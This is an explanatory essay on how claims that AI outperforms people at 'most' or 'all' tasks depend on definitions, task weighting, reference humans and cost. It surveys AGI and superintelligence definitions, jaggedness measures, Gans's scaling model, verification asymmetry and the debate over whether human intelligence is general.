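# From most tasks to all tasks: what broad AI capability does and does not imply

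## What "most tasks" and "all tasks" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many of the things people do, and do a good number of them better. Researchers, companies and governments describe this progress with phrases such as "most tasks", "virtually all cognitive tasks" or "every task", and attach labels to them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of a human being, and superintelligence means one well beyond that. A system that can do "most tasks" may or may not be close to doing "all tasks", although the phrases make the two sound close. The distance depends on what the remaining tasks are like and how the tasks were counted.

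Coverage is the share of a stated set of tasks that an AI system performs at or above a stated standard. The remaining tasks are those that people still do better, or that the system does not yet do acceptably. "Better than people at most tasks" means coverage above 50%, and "at all tasks" means 100%.

### Who says "most" and who says "all"

The best-known definition that uses "most" is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) separates two conditions in that definition, valuable work and autonomy, so a system that did the work only under constant supervision would not qualify. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, kept AGI in the company's mission in *Our principles* (2026) but did not define it again.

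Surveys of AI researchers use the word "every" when defining high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and asked most of them about HLMI, which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The wording goes back to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Respondents had to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a juror, and to judge whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anybody would adopt them. Another question asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The researchers put HLMI and FAOL about seventy years apart, although in principle the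 two should arrive at nearly the same time, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Superintelligence is a higher bar. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call for a prohibition that the nonprofit released in October 2025, concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An older definition, which *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) quotes from an earlier survey, describes an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, collects similar definitions, including the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's "nearly all" of the cognitive things that humans do. Hardly anyone writes "all" without qualifying it. Even the definition of HLMI, which appears to be the strictest of these, makes an exception for jurors.

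Writers use "AGI" both for systems that can do most tasks and for systems that can do all of them. Suleyman (2025), writing for Microsoft AI in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes AGI as the point at which an AI can match people at all tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economic model of automation, AGI performs all cognitive tasks at human level. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, use the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

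Public claims are looser still. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both said that AGI was here. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition, test or threshold. At the end of that month, a US executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Infobae reports that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now. That definition is broad enough to include a program that recommends films.

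### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) grades AI systems on two scales instead of drawing a single yes-or-no line. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

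The performance scale starts at Emerging, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the higher levels. Competent is the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert is the 90th, Virtuoso is the 99th, and Superhuman means better than everyone. Morris and colleagues, who first used the name Virtuoso, later changed it to Exceptional. Each level has a narrow version and a general one. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is Virtuoso Narrow. A system is Competent AGI if it reaches the 50th percentile across most tasks, so the definition still relies on the word "most".

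A single curve can show both scales. For a given list of tasks, let C(*p*) be the share on which the system reaches performance standard *p*. As *p* rises, C(*p*) stays level or falls. Suppose a system matches unskilled people on 95% of the tasks, the median skilled adult on 70%, and the 90th percentile on 40%, and beats everybody on 15%. It is Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but still Emerging if "most" means four-fifths. Although it beats everybody on some tasks, it is worse than an unskilled person on 5% of them. Researchers call this unevenness, relative to the human pattern of abilities, jaggedness. A system's capability floor is the level it reaches on its weakest tasks.

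Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* noted that Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks belong on the list, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human benchmarks. Morris told the magazine that finding the right tasks was still an active area of research. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme has only two values for generality, narrow and general. They proposed five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Their objection is a good one, because a two-way split can put a system that covers 55% of tasks in the same category as one that covers 99%, and most of the argument about AGI concerns systems between those two figures.

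Breadth in Morris's sense also partly reflects strength, because a very strong system clears a modest threshold on many tasks even if its abilities are uneven. It is useful to reserve the word "generality" for the narrower property of how evenly a system succeeds across different tasks of similar difficulty. A weak system can be more general in this sense than a strong one.

### Five choices behind any coverage claim

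Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open at least which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The answers can affect whether a system counts as AGI. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim passed under the family that measures task performance and failed under three others. It could not be settled under the economic family without evidence that AI had replaced labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is only an illustration, though a fair one.

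The difference between "most tasks" and "all tasks" depends mainly on five choices: the set of tasks, the reference human (the person or group the AI is compared with), the success threshold (the quality and reliability a result must reach to count as done), the cost, and whether one system has to do everything.

| Definition | Tasks | Reference human | Success threshold | Cost | One system or many |
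|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Outperform | Not stated | "Systems" |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task, apart from the advantage of being human | Human workers | Better | Cheaper than the worker | "Machines" |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Most non-physical tasks | Skilled adults | 50th percentile | Not stated | One system |
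| Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | Significantly outperform | Not stated | Not stated |
| Superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Reliably outperform, in perhaps a tenth of the time | Not stated | One system, possibly of millions of instances |

The list of tasks that AGI is expected to cover has shrunk over the years. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and get into a fight. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that the common definitions dropped physical work once it was clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.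 Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* uses "powerful AI" in this last sense, giving it every interface available to a human working virtually. Each narrowing of the list can raise the share of tasks covered even if the machines stay the same. OpenAI's charter draws a different boundary with "economically valuable work", which includes plumbing but may or may not include unpaid care. "Every task" is also ambiguous. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents considered physical manipulation when they thought about occupations but forgot it when they thought about tasks.

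Proposals for the reference human range from a randomly selected person to a large, hypothetical organization of experts. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Todd finds randomly selected people an uninteresting comparison because employers hire specialists. Genewein and colleagues propose a comparison with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. They also limit the experts to 2010 technology, because better tools raise the human standard, and people allowed any tool could always match a superintelligence by first building one.

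No single person outperforms everyone else at everything. The best surgeon alive is not the best translator, and neither is likely to be world chess champion. A system that must beat the best human at each task is therefore being compared with many different people at once. A machine with exactly the abilities of the most gifted person in history would fail that test on nearly every task. Failing it is poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, since people are the standard example of general intelligence and every one of them fails too. A machine that passed would be far above human level in the ordinary sense, so the phrase "all humans" suits a definition of superintelligence but causes problems in a definition of AGI.

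A milder version of the problem affects averages. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties (memory, reasoning, attention, social cognition and so on) and describe a hypothetical system that scores above the human median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share of people who could do the same would be 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or one in 1,024. The true share is higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but it must be well below half. The system beats half the sample on each faculty, but the people in that half change from one faculty to the next.

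The meaning of "most tasks" and "all tasks" also depends on when a task counts as done. "Outperform" compares a machine with people, but a client usually wants a result. A machine can outperform people at something they do badly and still be useless. It can also be good enough despite being slightly worse than people who are nearly perfect. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task, especially if the task has many steps. A system that succeeds nine times out of ten is reliable enough to draft emails, but not to administer anaesthetics.

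HLMI includes cost, which most of the other definitions leave out. Any claim that includes cost needs a date, because computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively by their own account, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,600 by machine and $200 by a person fails the "more cheaply" test today, but in two years the machine could do it for $100 or less. Coverage would rise without any change in the system's ability.

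The last choice, what counts as the system, is easy to overlook. The definition of HLMI refers to "machines" and OpenAI's charter to "systems", both plural. A hundred specialist programs that each handled one per cent of the tasks would together cover all of them, though none would be broad. Somebody would still have to assign the tasks and fit the results together, which is itself a task. Even with a single system, it can be unclear what to include. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, and they accept that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the harness, the software around it. The effect can be large. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning state between requests. Imas, an economist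 at Google DeepMind, goes further on economic questions and calls the solo AI agent "the wrong economic object". *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) therefore separates competence at individual skills from the ability of many agents to work together.

### How counting changes the figure

Even after one makes all five choices, a coverage percentage still depends on how one divides the work into tasks and weights them. If each task has a weight *w*, and *c* is 1 for a task the system covers and 0 for one it does not, then coverage is the sum of *w* × *c* over all tasks, divided by the sum of *w*.

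The share of tasks an AI system covers depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a system can do nine tasks that take an hour each but fails at a tenth that takes eleven hours. If every task has equal weight, coverage is 9 out of 10, or 90%. If tasks are weighted by hours, it is 9 out of 20, or 45%. If they are weighted by wages, and the long task pays five times as much per hour as the short ones, it is 9 out of 64, or 14%.

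Now suppose the long task is split into eleven one-hour steps, and the system can do ten of them but gets stuck on the eleventh. Coverage becomes 19 out of 20, or 95%, whether one counts steps or hours, but the long task is still unfinished. Splitting work finely tends to raise coverage in this way because the system gets credit for the parts it can do, and a large failure counts as only one small item.

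People do make such claims without listing the tasks or weighting them. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* puts current systems closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, and mentions serious weaknesses in the same sentence. That estimate is reasonable in conversation, but nobody can check it until somebody writes down what a researcher does and how much each part counts.

Theory does not supply neutral weights either. Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, which defines intelligence mathematically as average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose. The average gives more weight to tasks that a shorter program can describe, but these may not be the tasks people care about. Genewein and colleagues discuss restricting the set to tasks of current and future human interest, which again requires choosing which tasks to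 include. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a more practical score that adds up points for ten cognitive abilities and sets 100% at the level of a well-educated adult. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for storing long-term memories would score 90%.

A system that can do 90% of all tasks probably can't do 90% of jobs, because jobs combine tasks, and an employer who wants to do without a person needs the whole combination. Suppose that every job consists of ten tasks, and that whether the system can do one task is independent of whether it can do the others. The chance that it can do all ten tasks in a given job is then 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If the system could do 99% of all tasks, the chance would be 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%.

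Independence is a strong assumption, and real jobs are unlikely to satisfy it. With coverage still at 90% and ten tasks per job, the system can do no job from start to finish if every job contains exactly one of the remaining tasks. If the remaining tasks are all concentrated in a tenth of the jobs, it can do the other 90% completely. So 90% coverage is compatible with complete automation of anywhere from none to nine-tenths of the jobs. The share depends on which kinds of task remain. Manual work is concentrated in certain trades, while remembering what a client wanted last month is part of almost every office job. At full coverage, the system can do every job completely, which is why HLMI ought to imply FAOL. At any lower level, the share of tasks covered and the share of jobs fully automated can differ.

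The remaining tasks are also not a random sample of the original list, because they are the ones systems have not yet been able to cover. Success on the other 90% may therefore be a poor guide to them, or it may be a good one if whatever made the system succeed so widely also applies to the remaining tasks and they only need a little more of it. Both are empirical claims, and the percentage alone is compatible with either. This leaves the question of what a high coverage figure implies about the remaining tasks once the tasks, the reference human, the threshold, the cost, the system and the weights are all specified.

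## Theory: does breadth imply superiority everywhere?

A high coverage figure would be very informative if tasks differed only in difficulty, so that any system able to do a task could also do every easier one. A system with 90% coverage would then fail on exactly the hardest tenth of the list, and comparing it with a person would only require knowing which of them can do harder tasks. Real systems fail at some easy tasks and succeed at some hard ones, so how informative the figure is depends on how far they depart from this pattern.

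### Success plotted against difficulty

One formal measure of generality starts from a graph. Difficulty, *h*, runs along the bottom, and the share of tasks that a system solves at each difficulty, ψ(*h*), runs up the side. The area under the curve is the system's capability, Ψ. Generality depends on how narrow the drop from success to failure is. If *H* is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, with every level of difficulty counting equally, then the width of the drop, or spread, is

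*S* = √(Ψ × (2*H* − Ψ))

and generality is 1/*S*. If a system solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it, its average success lies exactly halfway to its limit. In that case 2*H* equals Ψ, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. A system that trades successes on easy tasks for successes on harder ones raises *H* without raising Ψ, which widens the spread.

Here are three systems on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10:

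| System | Capability Ψ | Average difficulty of successes *H* | Spread *S* | Generality 1/*S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves all tasks in the easier half | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves all tasks in the harder half and no others | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

If the tasks are spread evenly along the scale, all three systems have 50% coverage. For the system that does the easier half, the remaining tasks are the harder ones, and more capability of the same sort will cover them in order of difficulty. For the system that succeeds half the time at every difficulty, knowing how hard a task is doesn't help predict whether it will be among the remaining ones. The system in the bottom row would be strange, but software can partly resemble it. A program built around arithmetic progressions may continue quite hard series of letters but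 fail at an easy series that follows some other pattern.

This measure gives a condition under which breadth does imply superiority everywhere. If people and a machine both had perfect generality on the same scale of difficulty, and the machine were at least as capable, it would solve every task that people solve. Given perfect generality, a single success by the machine on a task too hard for any person would be enough to show this, without evidence that it was better at most tasks.

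The problem is the phrase "on the same scale". Chess is hard for people and easy for computers, while walking across a cluttered room is the reverse. This is known as Moravec's paradox. If tasks were ranked by how many people fail at them, human abilities would look orderly, partly because of how the scale was built, and a machine's abilities would look chaotic. This can be avoided with a scale that doesn't depend on people, such as the number of elements in a puzzle or the computation needed to solve it. But such a scale is much easier to devise for one type of puzzle than for a list of tasks that includes surgery and wedding planning.

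### The jaggedness index

Another approach is to drop the scale of difficulty and compare a model with a human population one task at a time. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, do this with z-scores. If a model scores *x* on a task where people average μ with a standard deviation of σ, its z-score is (*x* − μ)/σ, the number of human standard deviations by which it is above or below the human average. They clip each z-score to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one vastly superhuman result does not swamp the others. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all *N* tasks:

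*J* = √( (1/*N*) × Σ(*z* − mean *z*)² )

The index is zero if the model is equally far above the human average on every task, or equally far below it on every task.

As an example, Morris and colleagues compare two of Google's models with people on two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, people averaged 6.24 out of 15 (standard deviation 3.5), while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% (standard deviation 22.8 points), while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%.

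| Model | z-score, mathematics | z-score, visual puzzles | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model gained most where the older one was weak, so it is both stronger and smoother. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method and do not endorse the two tests. Two tests are too few to establish a trend, and these two use different comparison groups. The mathematics score compares the model with people who are already good at mathematics, while the puzzle score compares it with a broader group. Against ordinary adults, both models' mathematics scores would probably reach the limit of 3, which would make the indices 2.01 and 1.26.

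The tests also have maximum scores. Full marks on both would give z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, so a model that made no mistakes would still count as jagged. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 13.20 out of 15 in mathematics, which left its successor little room to improve except on the puzzles. Clipping can also hide growing strengths, since a model 3 standard deviations above people on one task and 30 above them on another would have an index of zero.

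*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) argues that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps improving while the worst remains well below human level. That could be true even as the index falls, since the tests and the clipped scores can capture little of the improvement in AI's best performance. But Coey gives no measurements, and two tests are far too few to show whether jaggedness is increasing or decreasing.

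### Why an average settles neither claim

If the human average is the standard, a model is better than people at most tasks when more than half of its z-scores are above zero, and at all tasks when every one is. The mean z-score is not enough to establish either. Suppose a model has z-scores of 3 on four tasks and −0.5 on six. Its mean is 0.9, but it beats the human average on only 40% of the tasks. Another model with a z-score of 0.1 on all ten tasks has a mean of 0.1 and beats the human average on every one.

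The mean and the index are more useful together. If the mean is larger than the index, more than half of the z-scores must be positive, however many tasks there are (this follows from Cantelli's inequality). Gemini 3 Pro meets this condition on this pair of tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro does not. The condition that guarantees "all tasks" gets stricter with every task added, because the lowest z-score can be as far below the mean as *J* × √(*N* − 1). With two tasks that distance is *J*. With 101 tasks it is ten times *J*, so the mean would have to be more than ten times the index to rule out a single task on which people do better. Actual profiles may be far from this worst case.

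Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes a related complaint about the ten-ability score in *A Definition of AGI*. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 58% on it despite a zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a generalized mean. Each of the *n* scores *s* goes to the power *p*, and the root comes afterwards:

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ( (1/*n*) × Σ*s*<sup>*p*</sup> )<sup>1/*p*</sup>

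At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities count for more, and in the limit of minus infinity only the weakest one counts. GPT-5's score drops from 58% at *p* = 1 to 16% at *p* = 0 (the geometric mean) and to zero at *p* = −1 (the harmonic mean). Averaged over *p* from −1 to 1, its score is 24%.

Fourati prefers stricter means because abilities depend on one another. For example, someone who can't remember the start of a problem will not reason well about the end of it. That is plausible, but the numbers are fragile. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, and GPT-5 gets 16% only because Fourati replaces its zero with a tiny constant. With ten abilities, making that constant a million times smaller would cut the result to about 4%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, where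 two versions of it got roughly 10% and 18%. But these percentages are on unrelated scales, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

Looking only at the weakest ability has a drawback too. Coey argues that if AI is very jagged, its average performance will be far above human level by the time its worst performance catches up. In the two-task case, a model whose index stayed at 1.50 would reach the human average on its weaker task just as it reached a z-score of 3 on its stronger one, which is better than about 99.9% of people. This also matters for the levels of AGI. Competent AGI originally referred to performance on most tasks, but Morris and colleagues now describe a level as a floor above which a system's strengths rise. Taken literally, a floor applies to all tasks, so a system would reach it later, perhaps much later, than it would meet the same standard on most tasks.

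### Does training raise everything at once?

Inferring "all" from "most" requires a mechanism that connects the tasks already covered to the remaining ones. The obvious candidate is that developers of current systems train one large model on a vast amount of material, instead of writing separate programs for law, chemistry and poetry. When they use more data and computing power, the model's performance tends to improve in many fields together.

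*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this mathematically. Tasks are points on a line. The AI has the correct answer at some points, scattered at random with an average density of λ, and interpolates between them. The true answers drift randomly along the line, so the AI's error is small near a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. At a distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the variance of the error is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. The paper represents scaling up as adding known points.

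Adding points can shorten a gap but never lengthen one, so scaling makes no task worse. But the gaps remain just as uneven relative to their average length, because the standard deviation of a random gap equals its mean at any density. Gans compares this to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long one, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer ones. With randomly placed points, the gap around a task is on average exactly twice as long as the average gap, so users run into weak spots more often than an average over gaps would suggest.

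Coverage can still rise quickly when jaggedness is constant. Suppose a task counts as done if the gap around it is shorter than some length *L*. Under Gans's assumptions, the share of tasks done is 1 − (1 + λ*L*)e<sup>−λ*L*</sup>. This share is 59% when λ*L* is 2, 91% when it is 4 and 99.7% when it is 8. At 16, all but about two tasks in a million are done. Two doublings of λ*L* take the system from a modest majority of tasks to nearly all of them, and on a finite list the remaining tasks soon run out. This is probably the best theoretical support for treating "most" as close to "all".

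This result assumes that new knowledge is spread evenly along the line. Gans notes that density could vary, in which case some regions would stay hard even at a large scale. Suppose a tenth of the tasks lie where known points are one-eighth as dense. When the system covers 99.7% of the ordinary tasks, it covers 26% of these and 92% of all tasks. It needs three more doublings to reach 99.7% in the sparse region.

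There is also evidence that more scale does not always help. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites research in which larger models did worse on certain benchmarks, and other research in which accuracy fell when a model used more reasoning steps. Both findings conflict with the idea that nothing gets worse, although a few exceptions are compatible with a general rise. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) proposes that the pattern of a system's abilities depends not only on scale but also on where training pressure accumulates, which depends partly on the choice of objectives and data. This remains a hypothesis until somebody tests it on a real training run, but it gives a reason why known points might be dense in some regions and sparse in others.

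### The remaining tasks are not a random sample

Selection matters because the tasks on which existing methods failed may have something in common. Suppose the results are easy to check for 80% of the tasks on a list and hard to check for the other 20%. A system does 98% of the easily checked tasks and 58% of the others, so it covers 90% of the list. Tasks that are hard to check then make up 84% of what remains. If the next year's progress halves the failures on the easily checked tasks and removes a tenth of the failures on the others, coverage rises only to 91.6%. A forecast based on how fast the system covered the first 90% would be far too optimistic.

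Ease of checking is a realistic choice for this example. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to complete but almost no time to check. Ease of checking matters in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Such training works poorly without a reliable way to score the attempts. *Asymmetry of Verification*, a post by the venture capital firm Founder Collective about a talk by Wei, says that AI's ability to master a task is proportional to how easily the task can be verified. Competition mathematics is at the easy end of this scale, and translation from Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and Canada, is near the hard end. There is no unit for ease of verification, so "proportional" is best read as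 "roughly in line with".

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology adds three more sources of unevenness. One of her examples is a colleague who spends nearly all her time managing the centre's finances. The colleague deals with several awkward university portals and with guidance that may be out of date, and she needs to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or call them. None of this takes exceptional intellect, but it would be very hard to paste into a model's input, whereas a programmer's code is already text. Her general point is that AI will do better where people can easily supply the context.

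Her other two sources are adversaries and the physical world. When a scientist uses AI to analyse data, nobody is trying to sabotage the work. But a system that handles messages from the open internet has to cope with people who plant misleading instructions in them, and a military system faces an enemy with good reason to mislead it. Toner argues that the physical world also matters in jobs that seem purely cognitive. An event planner can do a lot from a desk but may do the job worse without walking through the venue. Some materials research suits laboratory robots because a machine can mix the powders and measure the result, but her husband's chemistry involves building parts, finding out why they don't quite work, and in one case taping a takeaway container to the equipment.

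On verification, Toner contrasts mathematics and code with business strategy, event planning and arranging a child's summer camps, where it's difficult to say what the reward signal would be. She says continued jaggedness is consistent with AI eventually becoming better than humans "at most or all things", and she doesn't claim that any of these tasks is permanently out of reach. Her claim is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. Someone who accepts all four sources can still believe that "most" eventually leads to "all", but has a reason to expect a long interval between the two.

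A fair reply is that people face the same obstacles. A new employee doesn't know which office grants exceptions either, con artists fool people every day, and executives often can't tell for years whether a strategy was good. To be superior at such tasks, AI only has to beat actual human performance, which may not be very good. The reply is strongest for tasks that are hard to check, since human experts also learn little from late or ambiguous feedback. It is weaker for tasks that depend on context, because the colleague in the finance office has had years to learn that context and a newly installed system has not.

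Another reply is that the boundary keeps moving. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers who introduced the term "jagged frontier", points out in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) that very hard mathematics was outside the frontier until recently and is now inside it. The selection argument would have applied to mathematics before the methods changed. Mollick also borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system, and solving such a problem can release entire categories of ability at once. Selection makes the remaining tasks different from the rest, but it may also make them similar to one another. In the example above, 84% of the remaining tasks share the obstacle that their results are hard to check, so one good method for judging such results could bring most of these tasks inside the frontier in a short time.

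The selection argument therefore undermines a simple extrapolation from the first 90%, but it doesn't show that the last 10% will take long. That depends on how many separate obstacles there are. Toner lists four, and they appear to be distinct problems. Mathematics' move from outside the frontier to inside it is also weaker evidence of fast progress elsewhere than it seems, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. It shows that AI can master a hard task quickly when answers are either right or wrong, but that isn't evidence of similar progress on tasks like the summer camp example.

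### Could automated research repair the weak abilities?

Toner doubts but takes seriously the rival view that once AI systems can do AI research, they can work on whatever they are bad at until they are good at it. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they similarly acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and eliminate its relative weaknesses. If this is right, superiority in one field would eventually bring superiority in all the others. A fairly narrow system could start the process, since the argument does not require it to cover most tasks.

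AI does not need to do all of the research for this to begin. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that found engineering to be a major bottleneck in machine-learning research. A model that is excellent at software but mediocre at choosing research questions could therefore speed up research considerably, if its strengths match the real bottlenecks.

It is less clear whether the research could then repair every weakness. Researchers, human or artificial, need to know that a weakness exists and be able to tell when they have fixed it. That is simple for a task such as counting how often two lines cross, which leading models in 2024 struggled with even though they correctly answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions. It is harder for a five-year business strategy, unless somebody finds a good early sign of success. Chemistry experiments have to wait for reactions to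 finish. A determined adversary responds to each repair by looking for a new weakness. And the people who work at a university know how it handles its grants, so a better model would still have to learn this from them.

The argument is therefore more convincing for weaknesses in the model itself than for those that come from its situation. Its defenders can reasonably reply that people learn to run businesses and improvise laboratory equipment from few examples and little feedback. This shows that such learning is possible, and a method that learned as efficiently would overcome many of the weaknesses on Toner's list without a separate solution for each. But nobody can infer from this when automated research would find such a method.

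### Unpredictable failures

Selection concerns tasks on which AI is known to fail, but AI can also fail where nobody expects it to. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. A child who can work out how many apples are in three bags can probably do the same with pears. Mitchell describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

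A system can also be right for the wrong reasons. In another of Mitchell's examples, a network that classified skin lesions accurately relied partly on whether a ruler appeared in the photograph, because photographs of malignant lesions contained rulers more often. It would have kept scoring well until someone tested it on photographs without rulers. Examinations designed for people have a related flaw when used to test machines, because their designers assumed that no candidate would have memorized a large part of the internet.

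We can still measure coverage despite these reasons to be careful about what a test result implies. If somebody draws 1,000 tasks at random from a list and a system does 900 of them, its coverage of that list is about 90%, give or take two percentage points, no matter how its failures are distributed. But a system that did all 1,000 could still fail on up to 0.3% of the list at the usual level of confidence, which would be 60 failures on a list of 20,000 tasks. Sampling can therefore show that a system does most tasks without any theory of how tasks are related, but to conclude that it does all of them, we have to assume that success on the sampled tasks carries over to the rest. Mitchell's examples give us reason to doubt that assumption.

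Her contrast with people goes too far if it means that an AI's abilities are unrelated to one another, since a model that can solve hard equations can usually solve easy ones. The Apple experiment also dates from 2025, and newer models may cope better with irrelevant details. More fundamentally, a system can be superior even if its failures are unpredictable. A system that makes bizarre mistakes on 1% of cases is still better than a person who makes ordinary mistakes on 5%, at least where all mistakes are equally serious. But unpredictability affects how confident anyone can be that the system is better on a task nobody has tried.

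### If people are not general either

The discussion so far treats human breadth as the standard to match, which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) consider a mistake in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The four researchers, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that people are specialists in whatever helped their ancestors survive, and seem general only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, who plays far worse than an ordinary computer program. In their view, he seems good at chess only in comparison with other humans, who are bad at it as a species.

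From there they argue that universal competence is the wrong target for AI as well. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose three objects can each be labeled "yes" or "no", which allows eight possible patterns. Once a method is given two of the labels, two patterns still fit, one with "yes" for the third object and one with "no", so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. A method can beat chance only if the problems it is used on have some structure and it makes the right assumptions about that structure.

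They also argue that a model that learns many tasks at once can get worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for its limited capacity. This effect is called negative transfer. Finite effort spread over infinitely many tasks also leaves nothing for any one of them. They conclude that protein folding and laundry folding should be left to different AI systems.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of any of these, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may be right, since Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while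 Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it learns with the resources people have.

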